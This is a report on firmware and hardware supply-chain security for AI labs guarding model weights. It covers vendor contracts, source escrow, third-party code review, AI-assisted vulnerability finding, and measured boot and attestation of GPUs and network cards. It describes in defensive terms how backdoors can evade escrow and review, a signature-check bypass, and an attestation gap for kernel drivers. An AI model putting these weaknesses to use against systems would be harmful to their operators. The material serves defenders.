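Vendors often know about a flaw for weeks before they publish it. A lab can ask to be told as soon as the vendor knows attackers are exploiting a flaw, and to receive temporary protections if no patch is ready. The vendor may worry about leaks, so the lab will probably have to agree to strict confidentiality. A secret government order could forbid the vendor from telling anyone.

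The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now imposes some of these duties by law on companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. It took effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including secure design, security updates and technical documentation |

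A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. These deadlines already apply to products sold before the Act's main duties begin. The reports go to national authorities and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours for this. A lab could ask to be notified at the same time as the authorities.

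From December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates for at least five years, unless customers are likely to use the product for less time. The technical documentation must include an SBOM, as CISA notes. Regulators can demand to see the SBOM but customers cannot, so a lab that wants it needs a contract clause requiring it. The Act also classes network interfaces as "important" products, so their makers must follow a recognised standard or have an outside body assess the products.

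Regulators can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's main duties. For a company the size of NVIDIA, 2.5% of turnover is far more than any of the American settlements. The maximum for giving regulators false information is €5 million or 1%. The Act applies only to products on the EU market, but vendors usually sell the same chips and firmware everywhere, so labs elsewhere should benefit too.

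The Act should also strengthen labs' demands on subcontractors. A server maker that puts another company's network card in its product will have to exercise due diligence on that card, so it will need much the same evidence that the lab wants. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) is already promoting a project called Gemara to help companies use attestations for this purpose.

Subcontractors are a serious gap in most vendor promises. A DGX B200's firmware comes from at least nine companies, and the lab may have a contract with only one. Control SR-3(3) in the SL5 draft requires the main supplier to put the same security terms in its subcontractors' contracts, and Thiergart and colleagues extend the checks to "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". The PKfail incident shows why this is needed. Server makers shipped a test key that came from AMI, their boot firmware supplier. A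 clause passed down to subcontractors might have made someone responsible for checking, though it would not have stopped a careless engineer.

### How source escrow works

Source escrow is an agreement under which a third party holds the vendor's source code and releases it to the customer on stated conditions. The arrangement usually works as follows:

1. The vendor, the lab and an escrow company sign a three-party agreement. It sets out what the vendor must deposit, when the lab can have it and what the lab may do with it.
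2. The vendor deposits the material. It should do so again with every release, since the source of version 7 is of limited use to a lab running version 12.
3. The escrow company verifies the deposit to whatever level the customer has paid for.
4. If a release condition occurs, the lab requests the material. Typical conditions are that the vendor has closed, ended support or failed to fix a serious flaw in the agreed time.
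5. The vendor has a short period to object. A dispute goes to arbitration or court, and the lab has to wait.
6. The lab receives a copy and a licence to maintain the product for its own use. The vendor keeps ownership.

The cheapest verification confirms that the files open and match the vendor's list. For more money, engineers compile the source on a clean machine. They may then compare the result with the vendor's released binary, or install it on a real device to see if it works. For firmware, a lab should pay for at least the test build. A good minimum deposit is source code, build scripts and tests, which Thiergart and colleagues want labs to keep for their own components.

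Escrow companies have long reported that many of the deposits they test are incomplete or need the developer's help to compile. The true rate could be lower, because these companies sell the tests and customers may be more likely to order them for deposits they already doubt. There are few independent figures on how many deposits are incomplete or how often customers obtain a release. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that an untested deposit will build.

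Bankruptcy is the traditional reason for escrow. In the United States, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a customer keep its rights to licensed technology if the bankrupt vendor's estate abandons the contract, provided the customer keeps paying royalties. This protection also covers supplementary agreements, so lawyers usually describe the escrow agreement as supplementary to the licence. The rights cover the technology as it stood when the bankruptcy began, and nobody has to provide updates.

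A clause that releases the source only because the vendor filed for bankruptcy may be unenforceable, since American law restricts terms triggered by bankruptcy. A safer clause releases the source when the vendor fails to provide support, which may happen months before any filing. The rules differ in other countries, so a lab needs advice on the law of the vendor's home country.

### A network card without a vendor

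Intel stopped developing its Omni-Path cluster network in 2019, and a new company, Cornelis Networks, took over the products the following year. When another vendor ends a product line, there may be no company to take it over.

Suppose a lab has 10,000 NICs whose maker ends support and finds no successor. A few months later, researchers show that an attacker can take control of the card with a malformed packet. The lab's escrow agreement lists the end of support as a release condition, so the lab gets the deposit, but it needs several other things before it can fix any of the cards.

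To rebuild firmware from escrow, the lab needs all of the source. NIC firmware may include an operating system or communications code that the maker licensed from someone else and had no right to deposit. The lab also needs the build tools. The right compiler may be ten years old, or may check for a licence on a server that no longer exists. A copy of the maker's complete build machine would avoid most of these problems, if the contract requires one and the tool licences permit it.

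Once the source is released from escrow, someone still has to maintain the firmware. The source will not explain every chip fault that the firmware works around, and an engineer who removes one of these workarounds could crash the whole cluster. The lab could ask in the contract for hardware manuals and test equipment, and for the freedom to hire the maker's engineers if support ends.

The card will reject the repaired firmware unless it is signed with the maker's key. If the maker still exists, it can promise to sign the lab's builds for a fee. Putting the key in escrow would be dangerous, because a thief could use it against every customer with the same card. The best arrangement is for the maker to release one last update that makes the lab's cards accept the lab's own key. Some hardware can't do this, so the lab should test such an update on a sample card before buying all 10,000.

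The cost may still be reasonable. At invented but round prices, replacing 10,000 cards at $2,000 each would cost $20 million, before counting the downtime. Five firmware engineers at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, so $20 million would pay them for eight years. A lab with 500 cards would buy new ones, because they would cost only $1 million. The larger lab would still need to protect its servers in the months before the engineers had a fix.

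The Cyber Resilience Act helps only modestly here. According to one of its recitals, which are not binding, manufacturers should consider releasing their source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will maintain it.

### Why escrow does little against a backdoor

If the maker had hidden a backdoor in the same NIC, the escrow company would probably never release the source, because the maker would still be in business and issuing updates, and no release condition would be met. The source would stay in the escrow company's vault, where nobody would be responsible for reading it.

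Verification wouldn't find the backdoor either, because the escrow company checks that the deposit is complete and compiles, and malicious code can pass both checks. A dishonest vendor could also deposit clean source and ship a different binary. Comparing a test build with the released binary could reveal this, but only if the two should match exactly and the company investigates every difference. The comparison would miss a backdoor disguised as an ordinary programming mistake, because both binaries would contain it.

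A lab could add suspected compromise as a release condition, which would at least preserve dated copies of the source for investigators. But the lab would need grounds for suspicion first, and the vendor would probably object. To find a backdoor before it does harm, the lab needs the right to have someone inspect the source while the vendor still supports the product.

### Will vendors agree?

Control SA-4 in the SL5 draft requires purchase contracts for AI accelerators to specify security features such as memory isolation that the chip controls, encrypted links between chips, hardware attestation and protection against tampering. Labs must ask for these features early because they have to be in the design before tapeout. A lab that buys after tapeout can still ask for an SBOM or an escrow agreement. Thiergart and colleagues also want the contract to let the lab assess the chip before accepting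 it.

The draft also applies the lab's staff-vetting levels to developers at outside companies, and the higher levels include interviews with the developer's referees. NVIDIA seems unlikely to let a customer vet its firmware engineers this way.

Sceptics expect labs to get very little of this. Some people who have worked in high-security computing recall telling clients what real assurance would take, only for the clients to refuse, adopt a weak substitute and treat it as equivalent. NVIDIA has little reason to accept unusual terms while it can sell every GPU it makes to someone else. A lab that rents GPUs from a cloud company has even less bargaining power, because it may have no contract with the chip maker.

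Yet frontier labs sometimes get extraordinary terms. In October 2025, as part of a deal for six gigawatts of GPUs, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, in stages at one cent each. A company willing to agree to that could presumably have provided some firmware documentation too, but the public doesn't know whether OpenAI asked. Chip providers sit on the SL5 Task Force's executive track alongside decision-makers from the labs, so at least some vendors have heard the requests.

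A lab's leverage varies a lot between components. Several companies sell servers, BMCs and network cards, so a lab can refuse to buy from those that reject its terms. It has far fewer alternatives to NVIDIA's GPUs. A lab has the most leverage before it signs a large order, and vendors will find it harder to refuse several labs that ask for the same terms than one.

It makes sense to ask first for what the vendor can most easily provide. Any company that has sold to the US government or is preparing for the EU's rules should already have a signed attestation and an SBOM. Prompt notice of flaws and permission to test the firmware involve some expense, but mainly require the vendor to trust the lab. Escrow of GPU firmware, uncapped liability and changes to the chip will be much harder to win, and a lab that can't get them should record the refusal and plan its other defences accordingly.

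## Having the vendor's source code reviewed by outsiders

Under source escrow, customers usually cannot read the code while the vendor still supports the product. Some vendors let selected outsiders read the source while the product is still on sale, but usually don't give them a copy. The value of such a review to a customer depends largely on whether anyone can show that the customer's binary was built from the reviewed source.

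### Reading rooms run by vendors

Microsoft has let governments read Windows source code since January 2003, when German and French officials were talking about moving to Linux, whose source anyone can read. NATO and a Russian agency were among the first to join, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003). More than 40 countries and international organisations now take part, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*. They can read selected source code for Windows, Office, SharePoint Server and Exchange Server through a read-only web portal, and inspect it more deeply at four secure Transparency Centers. Microsoft typically requires agencies to study the code online before they visit.

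In October 2017, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky offered an independent review of its source code after the US government had banned federal agencies from using its products (Meyer, 2017, *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again*). Antivirus software is a fair comparison for GPU firmware because it has far-reaching access to a machine and its vendor updates it constantly. Kaspersky opened its first review centre, in Zurich, in November 2018, according to its *Global Transparency Initiative*. Governments and corporate clients can read source code, software updates and threat detection rules there. B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky advances Global Transparency Initiative* reports that they can also compile the code and check it against the public release, although Kaspersky may refuse a request on security grounds.

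In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned American sales of Kaspersky's software despite these centres, partly because the Russian government could compel the company to cooperate. Reviewing the current code cannot rule out a later malicious update. Kaspersky now lists centres in 13 cities, none of them in the United States.

Cisco's service is closer to what an AI lab needs, because it is open to customers and covers firmware. Cisco (2020) describes a secure room at a Cisco site where customers can examine and test source code, hardware and firmware. Cisco started the service in 2016 and charges for it.

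The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, instead uses specialist laboratories for its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme.

| Programme | Who may look | At what | With which tools | May they build the code? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Qualified governments and international organisations | Selected source code for major products | Searchable online viewer; deeper analysis at the centres | Not in the online viewer | No standard report |
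| Kaspersky | Mainly governments and corporate clients | Source code, updates, detection rules | Read-only access, with help from Kaspersky's staff | Yes | No standard report |
| Cisco | Paying customers | Source code, hardware, firmware | Inspection and testing at a Cisco site | Customers should ask before paying | No standard report |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Approved laboratories | Source code and design documents, and sometimes the physical device | Manual code review, and hardware attacks where the scope includes them | The framework does not require it | A signed summary with the firmware's hash, if the vendor agrees |

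### One review for many customers

Before S.A.F.E., a chip maker might have to open its code to a different auditor for each large customer. In an account published by IOActive (2023), a security firm that helped develop the programme, a former Microsoft security chief wrote that the company's cloud business required an assessment before it deployed any device or firmware, and that this did not scale. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) explains that the results also stayed with whichever customer had arranged the audit. Microsoft and Google set up S.A.F.E. with OCP so that many customers could rely on one review.

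A customer can request the review, but the vendor chooses the laboratory from an approved list. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) bars any laboratory that is controlled by a company it audits or affiliated with a seller of exploits. New laboratories serve a one-year probation.

The framework has three scopes, each of which adds to the one before:

- **Scope 1** covers the code and architecture, including memory errors, hard-coded passwords, leftover debugging functions and ways around the firmware signature check.
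- **Scope 2** adds the boundaries between components, such as a protected environment and the rest of the chip.
- **Scope 3** adds physical attacks, such as disturbing the power supply so that the chip skips an instruction.

A lab that relies on a GPU's confidential computing mode should want at least a Scope 2 review, since that mode depends on boundaries between processors. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a device in which unclear boundaries meant that the main system and a new protected environment could each exploit the other.

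The laboratory gives the vendor a detailed confidential report. It can also produce a short, cryptographically signed report for the public. The short report identifies the device and firmware by hash and lists vulnerabilities with a severity score for each. It becomes public only if the vendor requests it. The vendor may also withhold flaws that take a long time to fix, typically for up to 90 days. A short report with no open flaws could therefore mean that the vendor has fixed them all or that it is temporarily withholding some.

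Vendors' marketing can make a review sound more conclusive than it is. Kondziela and colleagues, who work at the approved laboratory NCC Group, stress that the review has no pass or fail result. Yet AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) calls the result a "certification", and the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* calls reviewed devices "approved". A product can have an endorsement while its published report lists unfixed flaws, so buyers have to read the report. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, since January 2026 buyers have also been able to compare products with S.O.L.I.D., a list of device-specific requirements.

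### The Caliptra review

The S.A.F.E. review of Caliptra, the open root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors, is unusually easy to follow because NCC Group published the full report. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes each stage of the review.

1. **Scope.** Microsoft hired NCC Group to examine the code in read-only memory, the first replaceable program and the main firmware. Its objectives included making sure that nobody could bypass the firmware check.
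2. **Review.** Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the code between 16 August and 14 September 2023.
3. **Fixes and retest.** The Caliptra team corrected the reported problems. NCC Group checked the corrections in the week of 9 October and found one more issue, which the team also fixed.
4. **Publication.** NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) followed on 18 October, with a short-form report in OCP's public repository.

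NCC Group reported 26 findings, two of them high-risk and 13 informational. One of the high-risk flaws made it possible to bypass the firmware signature check. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the chip around it, so a malicious chip could interfere at the right moment and make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image but then run a malicious one. Customers could not have detected this from the signature, which was valid.

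Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, but it contains hundreds of "unsafe" blocks where the programmer has switched off some of that protection. The reviewers, Kisliakov and colleagues, did not have time to examine them all, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach. They also had to use an outdated specification for one feature, because the newest draft was available only to members of a standards body. In their summary they describe every finding as fixed, but in the detailed list they mark one informational finding as "Risk Accepted", which normally means the developers chose to leave it.

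A review of closed GPU firmware would probably be harder than the review of Caliptra, which is small and has public source code that the reviewers could read without negotiating for access. Customers of a closed product would also usually see only the short report.

### Which vendors have taken part

According to Bryankel, AMD was one of the first GPU makers to prototype a short-form report, for its MI300X, in October 2023. A prototype for one product does not show that AMD has had every later release reviewed, as the framework requires.

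AMI completed reviews of its open-source BMC firmware, MegaRAC Community Edition, in 2024 and of the OneTree version in 2025. It has also had the community edition of its boot firmware reviewed, and AMI (2025) describes itself as the only independent firmware vendor with S.A.F.E. approval. The firmware on a lab's server is unlikely to match the hash in AMI's report, because server makers adapt such code for their own boards and many sell AMI's commercial version.

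These announcements mention no review of NVIDIA's firmware or of any network card. Intel makes network cards but demonstrated the programme with server platform firmware, and SK hynix published a report on a solid-state drive. Other vendors may have published reports since, and a lab can check OCP's repository for the exact firmware it runs. IOActive (2026) saw growing interest in the programme at an OCP meeting in Taipei in August 2026, though it has a commercial stake in the programme's success. The network card, ranked most dangerous in an ordinary cluster, seems to have had the least public review so far.

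When vendors allow outside reviews, reviewers find serious problems. AMD (2026) disclosed flaws in its EPYC server processor platforms that were found by its own audits and by third parties. One flaw could let a privileged attacker turn on a debugging interface and possibly read or change protected data. AMD does not say which audit found it.

### The source-to-binary match

The weak point of most review programmes is the link between the reviewed source and the customer's binary. As with an escrow deposit, the source a vendor shows may not be the source it builds the product from, and even an honest vendor could show reviewers the wrong version. An attack on the build system, like the one on SolarWinds, would also make the binary differ from the reviewed source.

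Reviewers can miss a backdoor even when the source code is public. In 2024 a developer discovered one in XZ Utils, a compression program that most Linux systems use. The attacker had put the script that activated it only in the release packages, so people who read the public repository would not have seen that script.

The best test of whether the source matches the shipped binary is a reproducible build, in which an independent party compiles the same source with the same tools and settings and gets an identical binary. Kaspersky's visitors can attempt something like this, but in a room that Kaspersky runs. For firmware, the reviewer has to exclude the vendor's signature from the comparison because only the vendor can produce it. Timestamps and file paths also often make untampered builds of the same source differ, and somebody has to explain every remaining difference.

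The S.A.F.E. short report contains a hash, so an AI lab can confirm that it has the release named in the report. But the framework does not require the reviewer to compile that release from the source it reviewed. If the reviewer copied the hash from a file the vendor supplied, the AI lab still has to rely on the vendor's word that the release matches the reviewed source. An AI lab that requests a review should ask the reviewer to build the release from that source on the reviewer's own machines, and to state in the short report that it did.

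The UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre is the best evidence of how difficult outside source code review can be. Huawei funded the centre, which opened in 2010, and its security-cleared staff examined the source code of Huawei's equipment for British telephone networks. In March 2019, the centre's government-led oversight board reported that Huawei's build process was too disorderly for staff to be sure that the code they had read matched the code on equipment in use. One product contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. The board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risk, and British officials blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Outside reviewers are unlikely to establish such a match during a short visit to a vendor's reading room when full-time experts could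 not do so with years of access.

### Reading a million lines

Suppose that a component has a million lines of source and that a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. One complete reading takes

1,000,000 ÷ 200 = 5,000 hours

or about three years of work for one person. A team of ten would need 12 or 13 weeks. A million lines is a plausible size for GSP firmware. Its main program had about 10 megabytes of machine code in 2022, which would be a million lines if each one compiled to ten bytes. At the same speed, the 30 person-days that NCC Group spent on Caliptra would cover about 48,000 lines.

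The vendor keeps changing the code during the review. If it releases new firmware every month, the version the team has read will be three releases old by the time it finishes. After the first review, reviewers can concentrate on what has changed, as they do under S.A.F.E. If each release changes 3% of the lines, they have 30,000 lines to read, which takes 150 hours a month. That is nearly a full-time job for one component. They could also miss flaws this way, because a change can create a flaw in code that stayed the same.

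A lab could reasonably skip much of the code, because the routines that parse network packets or check signatures deserve far more attention than those that control a fan. But an intruder who wants to hide a backdoor would put it in the code that reviewers skip.

### AI reviewers

AI systems made source review much faster in 2026. In January the OpenSSL project fixed 12 vulnerabilities, all found by the start-up AISLE with its AI system. Three had been in the code for more than 25 years, although that code is among the most closely examined in the world. In March, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had examined nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser's code in two weeks. It produced 112 reports, from which Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities and rated 14 as high-severity. In April, Mozilla released fixes for 271 Firefox vulnerabilities found by a stronger model, Claude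 Mythos Preview.

These results make the 5,000-hour estimate outdated for finding ordinary flaws. A million lines of code is roughly 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a model could read all of it 100 times for $10,000. Human reviewers at $200 an hour would cost $1 million for one reading. The model can also review many files at once and repeat the review for every release.

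People would still have to check the model's reports. If it produced 500 and each took two hours to confirm, that would take 1,000 hours, a fifth of the original estimate. Poor reports can waste much of this time. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless AI-written submissions. Checking is much easier when the model can run the program and demonstrate a crash, but firmware may only run properly on the vendor's hardware, so reviewers would need a test device or a good simulator.

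Deliberate backdoors are harder to find than accidental flaws. A model can recognise a memory error without knowing what the program is for, because the error breaks a general rule. A secret command that copies GPU memory may be correct code, so the reviewer has to realise that it should not be there. AI can at least help by listing every command and debugging function in the source, which S.A.F.E. already asks laboratories to describe. People can then compare the list with the vendor's documentation.

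The vendor also has to permit AI tools. A read-only portal like Microsoft's is poorly suited to running them, and a chip maker may not want to send its source to an AI company's servers. The vendor could run the model itself, or let a laboratory do so on machines with no internet connection. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies that included NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. A frontier lab could similarly offer a supplier early use of its best model in return for a review of the firmware in the lab's own cluster, with an outside laboratory checking the results.

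### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip and to submit supporting documents. The H20 was a less powerful version of the H100 that NVIDIA had designed to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

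NVIDIA denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that NVIDIA's GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have any, because hackers would eventually find and use them. That risk is a good reason for NVIDIA not to build a backdoor, but the denials do not prove that none exists, since a company that a government had secretly compelled to add one would probably say the same thing.

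A source review could have given China better evidence that NVIDIA's GPUs had no backdoor, though not proof. NVIDIA would have had to show the code for each of the GPU's internal processors and let the reviewers match it to the binaries. A backdoor could still be in the circuits, or in code disguised well enough that the reviewers took it for an ordinary bug. NVIDIA would also have had to show its most valuable code to a state that wants to replace its products.

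Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20, though security may not have been the main reason, since China also wanted to promote its own chips. China had brought NVIDIA $17 billion in the company's previous financial year, yet the only public evidence NVIDIA gave it was a denial. An American lab that asks the same question would probably meet resistance too, although NVIDIA might show a domestic customer things it would not show Beijing.

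### Borrowing a government's review

A lab usually cannot rely on a review that a government has already done. Microsoft's source programme is open to governments, but they have no general duty to share what they find, and the programme does not cover the closed components of a GPU server. A government that reviewed NVIDIA's firmware would probably have to keep the details secret.

An agency could still give a lab a simple verdict on a particular firmware hash. This would fit RAND's view that the national security community should judge which suppliers are extremely reliable. But intelligence agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. After the NSA's tool leaked, criminals and North Korean hackers used the same flaw in major attacks in 2017. A lab should therefore treat an agency's warning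 as very strong evidence of a problem, but its silence as only weak evidence that the firmware is safe. Most labs would find it more practical to request a S.A.F.E. review and ask the vendor to share the full report in confidence.

Each additional reviewer might exploit what they learn. Microsoft lists finding vulnerabilities among the uses of its online source viewer, and Fortune (2016) reported that the company was opening a centre in Beijing. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian defence agency's contractor review the source of ArcSight, security software that the Pentagon used. HPE said the review had found no backdoors and had not compromised the product. In 2025, after Chinese hackers attacked SharePoint servers, Microsoft restricted some Chinese companies' early access to details of new flaws. It had been investigating whether a leak from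 the programme that provided those details had helped the attackers. None of these cases proves that a reviewer used source access to attack customers, though a reviewer who did so would have little reason to reveal it.

AI makes a source code leak more dangerous, because someone with the stolen code no longer needs a large team to search it for flaws. AI also lets the vendor find the same flaws first, if the vendor runs a comparable model on the code before giving outsiders access.

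On balance, an AI lab should support source code review by a few vetted outside laboratories. The attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop may be able to steal the source anyway, so a few reviewers add limited risk, and the flaws they report can be fixed. The case for giving a rival state's agency access is much weaker, because the agency may have strong reasons to keep its best findings secret. An AI lab that negotiates source access should ask the vendor which governments have seen the same code, and when.

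## Measuring firmware when the hardware boots

A lab that has approved a firmware release still needs to know whether its servers are running it. The version number a server reports is weak evidence, because malicious firmware can report any number. Measured boot gives better evidence. As a device starts, it records a hash of each piece of code, and a verifier on another machine compares those hashes with the ones the lab expects.

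### How measured boot works

A device starts from its root of trust, usually code in read-only memory. This code hashes the next program before running it and stores the result, called a measurement, in a protected register. That program then does the same for the next, and so on until the main firmware or operating system is running.

The register has room for only one value, so the device combines each new measurement with the value already there:

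new = H(old ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-384, and ‖ means the device joins the two values end to end before hashing them. Software can extend the register but can't write an arbitrary value to it. Only a reset returns the register to its starting value.

Suppose each measurement is a number below 997, and a toy version of H multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The register starts at 0. An attacker changes only the main firmware, so its measurement becomes 131 instead of 587.

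| Stage | Genuine measurement | Register | Measurement after the attack | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| Main firmware | 587 | 242 | 131 | 783 |
| Settings | 902 | 428 | 902 | 250 |

For the genuine firmware, 31 × 214 + 587 = 7,221, which leaves a remainder of 242. The settings are the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 428 to 250 because it depends on every earlier measurement.

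The altered firmware cannot stop the boot loader from measuring it, because the measurement happens before the firmware runs. It could try to restore the register's expected value by adding an extra measurement. This is easy with the toy formula, where a measurement of 654 would bring the register back to 428, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement with SHA-384.

The register's final value shows that something changed, but not which component, so devices usually also keep a log of the separate measurements. The verifier recalculates the register's value from the log to check whether anyone has edited the log. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that contains a set of these registers.

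Measured boot records a hash of the firmware as it loads but doesn't stop bad firmware from running, so somebody has to read the measurements and act on them. A signature check does block bad firmware, but it accepts any release the vendor has signed that meets the minimum version. A lab that reads the measurements can instead insist on one exact release.

### Attesting an NVIDIA GPU

In a hardware attestation, a device signs its own measurements so that a verifier elsewhere can check them. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how this works on the H100:

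1. **Device identity key.** During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU, which only the SEC2 processor can use. At startup, the GPU mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key.
2. **Certificate chain.** A certificate is a signed statement about who or what owns a public key. The verifier collects five of them, which link the attestation key to the GPU, the GPU to NVIDIA's factory and model certificates, and those to NVIDIA's root certificate. Three of the five come from the driver, which an attacker may control, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of the root. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
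3. **Nonce.** The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The GPU has to include this nonce in its report. Without it, an attacker could save a report from a healthy GPU and send it again later.
4. **Signed report.** The GPU returns 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key. Each contains the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Because the records are separate, the verifier can see which one is wrong.
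5. **Comparison.** The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and fetches NVIDIA's reference manifests for those versions. A reference manifest is a signed file of reference values. If any measurement differs from the permitted values, the GPU fails.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the verifier produces, including whether secure boot is on and whether debugging features are off. A GPU with debugging enabled might run the right firmware and still let someone inspect its memory. The sample acceptance policy in NVIDIA's *Command Reference* requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off, and a customer can replace it with a stricter one.

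In a sample result for Blackwell GPUs published by Intel (2026), the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, and the certificates for the reference manifests expire in 2027. If someone extracted a GPU's identity key, its certificate would not expire soon enough to protect the lab. NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificate, and the lab's verifier would have to detect the revocation.

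Hardware attestation protects the weights only if a server that fails it is denied access to them. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a good way to enforce this. The model arrives encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only after the receiving server's CPU, GPU and software have all passed attestation. A server with the wrong firmware may still boot, but it cannot decrypt the weights.

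### Measuring the driver through the CPU

NVIDIA's reference manifests for "drivers" do not cover the driver that runs on the server's CPU. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that verification still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel module. Someone replied that the manifest covers the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

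This gap is serious because the kernel driver negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the CPU and the GPU. A modified driver could give those keys to an attacker even if the GPU passed every check.

The lab has to measure the driver on the CPU side. In NVIDIA's confidential computing design, the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory and isolates it from the rest of the server, using TDX on Intel chips or SEV-SNP on AMD chips. The CPU also measures the virtual machine as it starts and signs its own report.

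That measurement has to extend to the files on the virtual disk, and Linux has two features that can help. dm-verity uses a tree of hashes to check each block of a disk as the system reads it. If the CPU's measurement includes the hash at the top of the tree, changing one byte of the driver either changes the measurement or makes the disk unreadable at that point. IMA hashes individual files as the system opens them and can record the results.

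Intel recommends verifying the CPU and GPU together, because a GPU on its own isn't a complete protected environment. The CPU's report lets a verifier check the driver, which then sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU.

A lab that compiles NVIDIA's open kernel modules can calculate its disk image's reference value itself, and it knows which source code the modules were built from. The same image also contains closed libraries such as cuBLAS, for which a matching hash shows only that the server has the binary the lab selected.

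Labs that train without confidential virtual machines can measure the operating system and driver with a TPM, but they should check what GPU evidence they can still collect. Intel's C software for collecting this evidence, for example, requires the GPU to be in confidential computing mode.

### Network cards, switches and the BMC

Other devices can provide similar evidence through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. One device asks another for its certificates, sends a nonce and requests signed measurements. The GPU driver also uses SPDM to set up its encrypted session with the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards support SPDM, as do the BlueField-3 and the sixth-generation NVLink switch chip. (CoRIM is a standard format for reference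 manifests.)

NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives an unusually detailed account of what a ConnectX-8 measures:

| What the card reports | Does NVIDIA publish a reference value? |
|---|---|
| Hashes of its firmware | Yes |
| Hashes of the settings chosen by NVIDIA and the server maker | Yes |
| Firmware version numbers | Yes |
| Whether anyone has applied a debugging or support token since the last reset | Yes, and the expected answer is no |
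| Hash of hardware settings specific to that card | No |
| The lowest security version of firmware that the card will accept | No |

The last row helps a lab guard against rollback attacks. The lab can read the minimum from every card and find any whose minimum still allows an old release with a known flaw, though only a downgrade test shows whether the card enforces it. Only the newest version of the measurement format, 1.3.0, includes the minimum. Version 1.1.0 also doesn't report debugging tokens.

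NVIDIA probably publishes no reference value for the minimum because the right number depends on which updates the customer has installed. In its instructions for switch trays, NVIDIA advises verifiers to ignore any measurement without a reference value. A verifier that followed this advice for network cards would miss a dangerously low minimum, so a lab should set its own expected value.

The older ConnectX-7 has a much shorter reference manifest. One decoded on the IETF wiki page contains four hashes and a single version field, which NVIDIA had not documented for that card. The values don't identify the product they belong to, so the verifier has to choose the file by its name. NVIDIA's certificate for signing these manifests is valid until the end of 2039 and uses the P-384 elliptic curve. If the undisclosed findings of December 2026 affect elliptic curves, an attacker might be able to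 forge reference values as well as firmware signatures.

On NVIDIA's switch trays, the BMC sends SPDM requests to the external root-of-trust chips that protect the BMC itself, an FPGA, the CPU's boot firmware and the NVSwitches. Each chip measures itself and the component it protects.

If the root-of-trust chip signs the firmware measurements, a compromised BMC can withhold them but can't alter them, which makes it harder for the BMC to misreport its own version. The lab needs a verifier outside the server to choose the nonce and check the signature. If an administrator just reads a "verified" message on the BMC's web page, the lab is still trusting the BMC.

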